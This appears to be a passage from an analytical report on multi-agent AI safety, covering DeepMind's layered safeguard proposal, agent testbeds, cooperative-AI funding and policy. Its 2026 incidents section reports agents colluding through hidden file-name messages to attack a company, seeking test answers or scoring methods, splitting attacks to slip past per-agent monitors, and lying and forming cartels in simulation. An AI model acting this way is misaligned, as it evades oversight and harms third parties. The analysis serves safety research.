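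The paper credits the idea to Eric Drexler's 2019 description of superintelligence as a collection of limited services, and cites Dafoe and colleagues on the connection with cooperative AI. Its own contribution is mostly the safeguards it proposes.

### Twenty-seven safeguards in four layers

| Layer | Purpose | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Market design | To set rules for dealings between agents | A controlled environment with monitored exits; identities tied to legal owners; automatic halts |
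| Safety of each agent | To admit only reliable agents | Resistance to attack; a dependable off switch; separate containment |
| Monitoring | To catch what the rules miss | Live indicators of risk; searches for intelligence cores; trained human overseers |
| Regulation | To supply authority from outside the market | Legal liability; insurance; limits on concentrated power; international standards |

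Several of the market rules charge agents for harm they cause others. Suppose Ada's agent can save her 1p by storing a note in a database it shares with 200 other agents. The note nearly duplicates an existing one, and it costs the other agents 0.01p each, or 2p in total, by making their searches slower and less accurate. Ada's agent will store the note unless it is charged the 2p. The paper suggests basing the fee on how similar a new entry is to existing ones, though it accepts that duplicates are sometimes useful.

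Another rule requires an agent to put down a deposit before it takes on risky work. If an agent can gain £100 by cheating and would lose a £500 deposit if caught, cheating pays unless the chance of getting caught is above 20%. The deposit therefore deters cheating only if detection is reliable enough. In the proposal, another AI system decides whether the agent behaved badly, so somebody also has to protect that system from manipulation.

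The four layers are meant to catch dangerous events that the others miss. If each misses one event in ten, and their failures are unrelated, all four will miss only one in 10,000. But if a single trick gets past all four one time in 100, the combined failure rate is at least one in 100, a hundred times as high. Tomašev and colleagues say the failures need to be largely uncorrelated. That may be hard to achieve if the agents, their automated overseers and the judges of their contracts all run on similar language models.

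Finding clusters requires more than watching each agent or pair. If an overseer investigates any two agents that exchange more than ten messages a day, twenty agents can exchange 950 messages a day, five for each of their 190 pairs, without setting off an alarm. *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (2026), which proposes institutions for an economy of AI agents, takes up the patchwork hypothesis and acknowledges that its own design monitors agents and pairs but can't detect a group that is becoming an intelligence core. The hypothesis has therefore had some influence on later designs, though this one lacks cluster detection, its most distinctive safeguard.

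### Would the safeguards work?

The hardest problem for the proposal is that an agent market is useful only if it affects the outside world. An advertising agent is no use to Ada unless it can buy real advertisements, but a dangerous group of agents could act through the same channels. Tomašev and colleagues call this the leakage problem. They want people to review and approve important actions first, but concede that the agents could overwhelm or manipulate the reviewers.

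The number of approvals could easily become unmanageable. If a million agents each take 100 actions a day and 1% of those need approval, people will have to make a million checks a day. At five minutes a check, that would take more than 10,000 people working eight hours a day. The paper proposes starting with narrow uses that are easy to control and learning from them which designs work. This is a sensible way to begin, but it doesn't show that the design would work for a large open market.

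It is also unclear why every owner of AI agents would join a controlled market. Google DeepMind's *Investing in multi-agent AI safety research* (2026) predicts that millions of agents from different organizations will soon deal with each other online. Owners who stay outside a controlled market avoid the cost of its safety checks and can charge less. The paper recognizes this danger among competing agents and suggests safety certificates that would let careful owners charge more. That works if customers value the certificates. Where they don't, governments would have to require safeguards, and the paper asks for common international standards so that unsafe agents can't move to countries with weaker rules.

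Central control of the identity register and automatic halts creates a further risk, because whoever captures these systems could switch off the safeguards or use them as a weapon. Tomašev and colleagues say that a powerful group of people or the patchwork AGI itself could capture them. They call for ways to keep the people in charge accountable but do not specify any.

A critic could also object that the cost argument doesn't show that the network would become general first. It explains only why Ada would use cheap specialists even if one expensive model could do everything. The claim that the network would come first depends on single models staying patchy. As evidence, the paper stated that most models could not complete software tasks that take a person three hours. METR, a research organization that measures how long a task models can complete, put Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or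 more in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026). Single models may well become general before any network does. Even then, as the paper points out, a generally capable model would have to deal with other agents, so many of the same safeguards would still be needed.

A more doubtful claim is that a network may be easier to govern than one powerful system, because overseers can watch the dealings between agents but can't easily see what goes on inside a model. This is true of agents that have to communicate. However, two copies of one program can each work out what the other will do without sending a message, as the florists' agents could if they were identical. Tomašev and colleagues count shared models as an advantage for coordination, but they also cite evidence that pricing algorithms can learn to keep prices high without communicating. To catch agents like these,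 overseers would have to judge results, such as prices, as well as messages.

Six months after the proposal, Google DeepMind and its partners announced their joint call for outside research. At the time, Google DeepMind acknowledged that nobody yet had the tools to predict, measure and monitor sudden changes in large groups of agents.

### Who worked where

No DeepMind team named for cooperative AI appears in known public records. The nearest known equivalent is the Game Theory & Multi-Agent team. *Developing, Evaluating and Scaling Learning Agents in Multi-Agent Environments* (Gemp, Anthony and colleagues, 2022) summarizes the team's work, which ranged from finding approximate solutions to games to training simulated humanoids in team tasks. The journal's page for the paper lists the team as the affiliation of all 27 authors. Four of them, Edward Hughes, Yoram Bachrach, Kevin McKee and Kate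 Larson, are among the eight people who wrote *Open Problems in Cooperative AI*.

Leibo and Thore Graepel are not on the author list. This suggests that they worked in other teams, but the list may omit some members. It is also unclear whether DeepMind later renamed the team, merged it with another or closed it.

Leibo has the longest continuous record, appearing as a DeepMind researcher on work from 2017 to 2025. The Cooperative AI Foundation called Vezhnevets and Leibo the primary architects of Concordia when it announced version 2.0. None of these sources names his team.

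Graepel left for Altos Labs, which works on rejuvenating cells. He had returned to Google DeepMind by October 2025 and was leading a team on "post-AGI futures", according to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Thore Graepel Joins Board of Trustees* (2025). Hughes later co-led Google DeepMind's AI Scientist team and then left. Foresight Institute's *Ed Hughes* lists him as chief scientist at Inherent, a London laboratory that builds AI to discover new knowledge. They may have kept collaborating after these departures, since RankDBLP's *Joel Z. Leibo* lists a 2025 preprint by Hughes, Graepel, Leibo and six others.

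Allan Dafoe, the first author of *Open Problems*, was head of DeepMind's Long-term Strategy and Governance Team, according to *Allan Dafoe*, an undated profile from CSER, a Cambridge research centre. A recruitment post by vishal on the EA Forum says the team maps the long-term risks and opportunities of AI and recommends better ways to govern it. By July 2024, according to Dafoe's *Select Recorded Talks*, he was Director of Frontier Safety and Governance and oversaw both policy and tests for dangerous abilities. The company may have renamed his team, or he may have changed jobs.

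*Distributional AGI Safety* has five authors, none of whom were among the eight who wrote *Open Problems*. One of the five, Simon Osindero, had also worked on both Concordia papers. Interest in multi-agent safety therefore seems to have spread to other people in the company, without one permanent team.

### Who uses and maintains the software

Ecosyste.ms, a website that tracks open-source software, gives comparable figures for the two testbeds on its pages *dm-meltingpot* and *gdm-concordia*. The figures date from between mid-2025 and September 2025. Stars are bookmarks that users leave on GitHub, which hosts the code, and pull requests are proposed changes.

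| | Melting Pot | Concordia |
|---|---|---|
| Stars | 729 | 1,007 |
| Downloads in the latest month | 1,283 | 2,768 |
| Changes to the code in a year | 64 | 574 |
| Accounts that made those changes | 4 | 21 |
| Pull requests in a year | 48 | 70 |
| Pull requests from bots | 46 | 50 |

Concordia is newer but had more than twice as many downloads and nine times as many changes. Neither testbed is widely used, and each has fewer users than downloads because automated systems often download a package every time they test other software.

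DeepMind promised to maintain Melting Pot and extend it "in the coming years". By 2025 it seems to have maintained the software but extended it little. Nearly all of that year's pull requests came from a bot that updates the software's dependencies. These figures miss some work by DeepMind's staff, who mostly change the code without a pull request. John Agapiou, for example, had made 321 changes but appears with only one pull request. Even so, 64 changes in a year is slow for a project with 510 in total. MeshKore's *meltingpot* (2026), a less reliable directory, shows 813 stars and some activity in April 2026, so people were still finding the software.

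Concordia depends heavily on a few people. Leibo, Vezhnevets and Agapiou made 755 of its 885 changes, or 85%. If two of them moved to other work, the project could slow down quickly. DeepMind also warns that neither testbed is an officially supported Google product. Concordia had four releases in the first ten weeks of 2026. The *Concordia* page on PyPI, the main index of Python software, still lists the last of these, from 6 March, as the current version, so the pace may already have slowed.

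The clearest sign of outside use is a web application from the United Nations University, which has no obvious tie to the Cooperative AI Foundation. The application lets people build Concordia simulations without writing code. The university announced the release of its source code in *The Concordia Simulation Builder Is Now Open Source* (2026), after a conference presentation in Porto. But the application is for social simulation in general, and its existence doesn't show that anyone has used it to make AI agents safer.

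### A new method and a wider purpose

The move from trained game agents to language models changed the method of testing cooperation. Melting Pot measures whether trained agents can cope with partners they have not met, and Vezhnevets and colleagues describe the Concordia contest as a test of how well language-model agents' strategies carry over to new social situations. *Incentives to Build Houses, Trade Houses, or Trade House Building Skills* (2024) compares the two methods in simulated worlds with different systems of government.

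The software's purpose also widened. Melting Pot is for evaluating agents, but Concordia's designers intended it from the start for other uses too, including psychology experiments and simulated trials of phone apps. Safety is a small part of Concordia's purpose. In 2025 the project's description listed AI ethics among its uses but not AI safety. The current PyPI description lists "AI safety and ethics", along with social science, neuroscience, economics and producing training data.

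The change of method also affects what the results mean. A trained agent pursues its reward, so if two of them ruin each other, the game's incentives are the likely cause. The 2023 Concordia paper states that its agents are neither reinforcement learners nor rational maximizers of their own interests. If the designer describes Ada's agent as an honest local florist, the agent may bid low because an honest florist would, even though a high bid would pay better. Its cooperation would then depend on what the language model has learned about florists, and might disappear if the designer wrote "ruthless" instead of "honest".

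A designer who wants to study incentives can still build an agent that weighs its options, and the February 2026 release added a ready-made "rational actor" for this purpose. Concordia's marketplace could also host a small first trial of the fees and deposits in *Distributional AGI Safety*, which contains no experiments. The trial would need agents that try hard to get around the rules, because almost any safeguard would look effective with polite role-players.

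## Policy texts, new funders and later entrants as evidence of influence

Since 2024, regulators and new funders have taken up multi-agent safety, and the Cooperative AI Foundation claims some of the credit. Its most specific claim is about the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which companies can sign to help show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The foundation's trustees wrote that it joined the consultation in 2024 and took part in two of the working groups, and that later drafts included a majority of the additions it proposed on multi-agent risks.

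### What changed in the EU code

The first draft came out on 14 November 2024, according to the European Commission's *Commission publishes first draft of General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence Code of Practice* (2024). A law firm's summary, Gilbert + Tobin's *EU's draft AI code*, gives that draft's sources of systemic risk, meaning risk on a scale that could affect the whole EU market. One of them was "colluding" with other AI systems. By March 2025 the European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) had three entries on the subject:

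- "colluding" with other AI models or systems
- miscoordination or conflict with them
- interactions with them

The final *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, July 2025) kept all three almost word for word.

The first two entries support the Foundation's claim because they match the three types of failure in its own report on multi-agent risks, a short version of which it had presented during the consultation. However, collusion was already in the first draft, so the Foundation can take credit for that entry only if it had raised the subject before November. Others could have raised it too, since the opening consultation drew 427 submissions and the first two drafts drew several hundred responses each. Miscoordination and conflict are more likely to be the Foundation's additions, although they may also have been in the first draft, because a law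 firm's summary can leave entries out. An outsider would need a list of the Foundation's proposals to check the word "majority".

The entries also carry less weight than their place in an official code suggests. A company that signs must always assess four risks: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. It decides which other risks are systemic by listing possible risks and considering their nature and sources. The code lists collusion and conflict among those sources, so a company must consider them but does not have to treat them as systemic risks.

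Suppose that Ada's and Bo's agents, and those of 100,000 other shops, run on one company's model and learn to keep prices high together. The code lists economic security as an example of what could be at risk, so the company should consider whether this collusion could do serious harm across the EU. If the shops' agents ran on models from five companies, it would be less clear who had to act, because each company assesses its own model. Under the code, companies should consider interactions with other systems, but no signatory is responsible for the market as a whole.

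In *A Wake-Up Call for Governance of Multi-Agent AI Interactions* (August 2025), Foundation staff members Fernández Ashman and Bieńkiewicz called the code the first governance framework to acknowledge the risks of multi-agent interactions. They may be right, but they had an interest in saying so. They also wrote that the code sets out duties for providers of AI systems, but this part of it applies only to providers of the most capable models.

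European standards are due to replace the code by 2027. The Cooperative AI Foundation has invited Sebastian Hallensleben, who chairs the committee working on them, to speak at its seminar *When AI Agents Meet*. The seminar builds on a workshop it ran with the Brookings Institution, an American think tank. The memo from that workshop, *New Memo* (2026), recommends standard identities for agents, tests of how they interact, continuous monitoring, incident reports, and incentives such as insurance and legal liability. The Foundation clearly has access to people who write rules, but the standards will be a better test of whether they take its advice.

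### The 2025 report and its readers

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* divides failures into three types by the agents' incentives. In miscoordination, agents want the same thing but fail to act together. In conflict, their goals clash, and in collusion, they cooperate in ways that harm others. It also lists seven factors that can lead to these failures. Agents may lack information that others have, or be unable to make believable commitments. Small changes can spread through a network, training or competition can favour harmful behaviour, and agents that keep adapting to each other can make a system unstable. A group may also develop abilities or goals that none of its members has ("emergent agency"), and connections between agents give attackers new ways to attack.

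The clearest example of independent use is *Multi-agent risks*, an article for general readers by the law firm Gilbert + Tobin. It presents the report's argument that people underestimate how much multi-agent risks differ from single-agent risks. The firm attributed the report to the "Cooperative AI Institute", a mistake that suggests it had no close ties to the Foundation.

Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources has also paid for research on a closely related subject. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) follows up earlier work on systems in which one organization controls all the agents. The funding shows that official interest extends beyond the Foundation's usual partners in Europe and America, but not that the Foundation's report created that interest.

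### What attendees said about the summer school

The Foundation also uses surveys as evidence of its influence on people. Its 2024 summer school had 46 attendees, and 74% (34 people, if everyone answered) reported that it made them more motivated to pursue careers in cooperative AI.

This is weak evidence that the school changed anyone's career. Most attendees were students who had just started a PhD in a related topic or hoped to start one soon, so many would probably have entered the field anyway. Their hosts surveyed them shortly after an enjoyable few days in California, and people who feel more motivated do not always act on it. The figure could also understate the benefit, because someone who arrived fully committed could learn a lot and still report no increase in motivation. A better test would compare attendees' later work with that of similar applicants who just missed a place.

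The 2026 summer school's role in recruitment is hard to separate from its support for people already in the field. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *'Cooperative AI Summer School 2026' Event Recap* (2026) describes five days in Toronto with 45 participants. Nathaniel Sauerberg, one of the four winners of the best-project prize, had worked with the Center on Long-Term Risk on surrogate goals by 2023, so the school may have helped him but did not introduce him to the subject.

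Most of the 38 senior researchers at the Foundation's 2024 retreat said it had led to new projects or collaborations. Those answers are more useful than a reported rise in motivation, because anyone with a list of the projects could check whether they went ahead.

### The joint funding call

The $10 million funding call of June 2026 is better evidence of influence than a survey, because other funders joined it. The Foundation's partners were Google DeepMind, the research philanthropy Schmidt Sciences and the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government body. Google.org, Google's charitable arm, supported it.

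The funders want research on large populations of agents that belong to different owners. The Cooperative AI Foundation announced four priorities:

- realistic testbeds, such as simulated marketplaces
- the science of agent networks, including how groups gain abilities and why they fail
- tests of the systems that agents use to establish identity, reputation and commitments
- ways to monitor groups of agents and limit the harm they do

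The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World* gives the full terms. Projects can last one or two years, and applicants can request up to $300,000 in the first tier or $300,000 to $1 million in the second. The whole fund would cover ten of the largest grants, or thirty-three at the top of the first tier. Universities and nonprofits can lead projects, but companies can only join as partners. Reviewers also consider whether commercial interests are unlikely to solve the problem, which should keep the fund from paying for work that AI companies would do anyway.

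The fund could be almost twelve times as large as the Foundation's new research awards in 2024 (about $855,000) and more than two and a half times the total of the seventeen grants the Foundation had published by July 2025. One or more of the funders will pay for each successful project, but they have not announced how much each will contribute, so the Foundation's own grantmaking has not necessarily grown. Schmidt Sciences, which manages the call, normally funds long projects one year at a time and does not guarantee later years, so researchers may receive less than the full $10 million. The funders expect to announce awards in autumn 2026, and the Cooperative AI Foundation's blog had listed none by 9 September, a month after applications closed.

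The call credits the Foundation's 2025 report, Google DeepMind's *Distributional AGI Safety* and the plan for an ARIA programme as its inspiration. It also cites all three founding texts of 2020. These citations show where the ideas came from, but the Foundation, DeepMind and ARIA were partly citing their own work. Schmidt Sciences' decision to take part is more persuasive evidence of influence, because it wrote none of the three texts that inspired the call.

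### ARIA's Scaling Trust programme and newer companies

ARIA's own programme, Scaling Trust, has nearly £50 million, about twenty-nine times what the Foundation spent in 2024, although ARIA will presumably spend it over several years. According to ARIA's *Funded projects*, the programme funds tools and theory that would let AI agents coordinate securely on people's behalf. One aim is to let agents make enforceable contracts with each other without an intermediary.

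A contract of this kind could solve the florists' problem. Suppose Ada's and Bo's agents each lock up £150, which they forfeit if they bid high. If Bo's agent bids low, Ada now loses £150 by bidding high and £100 by bidding low. If Bo's agent bids high, she loses £350 by bidding high and £300 by bidding low. Her agent therefore bids low in either case, as does Bo's. Any forfeit above £100 would work. But the search company could still reasonably complain of bid-rigging, and better contracts would make the rigging more reliable. Secure coordination therefore helps safety only if someone also decides which agreements agents may make.

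ARIA's first group includes seven projects on tools and two teams working on theory. Amanda Prorok's team at Cambridge is putting watermarks into robots' movements so that others can verify how the robots are controlled. Tariq Elahi at Edinburgh is building an AI system to examine the security of protocols that agents use. One of the theory teams is studying models that produce a checkable proof with each answer. More teams can join each quarter, and the finished tools will compete in a contest called the Arena, where opponents will try to break them. The work has just begun, so there is little output to judge.

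ARIA's programme seems to have drawn on different people from the Foundation's. None of the nine researchers ARIA names as leading its tools projects appears on the Foundation's list of seventeen grants. Most of these projects are in cryptography, computer security and robotics, whereas the Foundation has mainly funded game theory and machine learning. ARIA has not simply taken over the Foundation's programme, though it may have read the earlier agendas.

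Companies such as Softmax have also begun to study alignment among many agents. Their entry into the field shows that some people thought the subject was worth building a business around, but it doesn't show that the research is succeeding.

### The incidents of 2026

During a cybersecurity test in July 2026, a large group of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Anderson's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* (2026), the agents used file names in a hacked software store as a hidden message board. They called themselves a "swarm" and shared methods of attack, and one reasoned that it should continue because its peers were doing so. METR's investigation, published the same day as Anderson's article, found that about 700 of roughly 1,200 agents took part. The UK AI Security Institute also reported that copies of Anthropic's Mythos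 5 had used public code repositories to coordinate across separate tests.

Anderson, the Foundation's research strategist, argued that a group of agents may be unsafe even if each member is safe. A hacking group had exploited this weakness in a spying campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025. It had Claude divide the work into harmless-looking tasks, then gave them to separate agents. For example, one agent might list a company's staff, another copy its login page and a third write a friendly email about passwords. A monitor that checked each agent separately might miss the fraud. But groups are not always more capable. Anderson cited Anthropic results in which coordinated agents found about as many software flaws as agents working alone, once the researchers adjusted for how much text each had processed.

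A second danger is that many agents may fail together. If each of 100 agents has a 1% chance of misbehaving and their failures are unrelated, one will misbehave on average, and the chance of ten or more doing so is below one in a million. If one message can make them all misbehave, and there is a 1% chance that they see it, the average is still one, but the chance that all 100 misbehave at once is 1%. Anderson therefore recommended monitoring a group with different AI models from the agents in it, ideally from a different family.

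Anderson also expected rogue groups to have more ambitious goals than the agents that form them. An agent with a large goal has more reason to recruit help, and groups that survive removal attempts are likely to be the most persistent. The July agents seem to have looked for others mainly after getting stuck, which fits the first part of this argument. But he accepted that the evidence was mixed, since the group never moved on to a larger goal. He thought the agents wanted the answers to their test, while METR concluded that they mainly wanted to learn how it was scored.

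Training agents to cooperate may cause different problems from training them to resist each other. OpenAI believes that training agents to work under a coordinating agent contributed to the attack by teaching them to defer to others. When Anthropic trained Claude to resist hostile agents, Claude lied, threatened rivals and formed illegal cartels in a simulated business contest. These behaviours disappeared when Anthropic left out both that training and some business-specific training. Developers who try to prevent collusion could therefore increase conflict, and vice versa.

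Anderson wrote that "none of this was unanticipated" and cited the Foundation's 2025 report as one of the warnings. The report had included collusion, emergent agency and new security problems, but its three types of failure and seven risk factors would have covered almost any accident involving several agents. A forecast of which failure would come first, or how soon, would have been more impressive.

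The July attack also differed from the cases that the field was mainly set up to study. All the agents belonged to OpenAI, so there was one principal rather than many. OpenAI had turned off its monitoring for the tests and used models with fewer restrictions on hacking. The attack is strong evidence that agents can organize themselves when nobody wants them to, but much weaker evidence about how agents from rival companies would behave in an ordinary market.

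### What explains the new interest

The July incidents cannot explain the joint call, which opened a month earlier, or ARIA's programme, whose plan came before the call and is cited in it. The incidents have probably drawn more attention to the subject since August. The spying campaign disclosed in November 2025 came early enough to influence the call, but the funders did not mention it in their announcements.

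Google DeepMind gave the expected spread of agents as its main reason for funding this work, and thought that the complexity of their interactions was outpacing existing safety models. The spread of agents explains the timing of the funding better than the earlier research does, because the research agendas had been public since 2020, but these larger funders began funding the field only when companies were deploying agents.

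The earlier bodies probably had more influence on what the new money is for. The call's focus on agents with different owners and its concern with conflict and collusion closely follow their work. But the EU's drafters had listed collusion by November 2024, and most of ARIA's first teams came from outside the Foundation's circle. Some form of multi-agent safety research would probably have attracted money without the Foundation, perhaps with more attention to security and less to bargaining.

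The awards from the joint call should provide better evidence. In 2024 the Foundation could find only three proposals to fund, so a strong set of projects would suggest that the supply of researchers has improved. If many of the winners are the Foundation's former fellows, grant recipients or summer school students, its training may have helped produce them, though the funders may also have chosen people they already knew.
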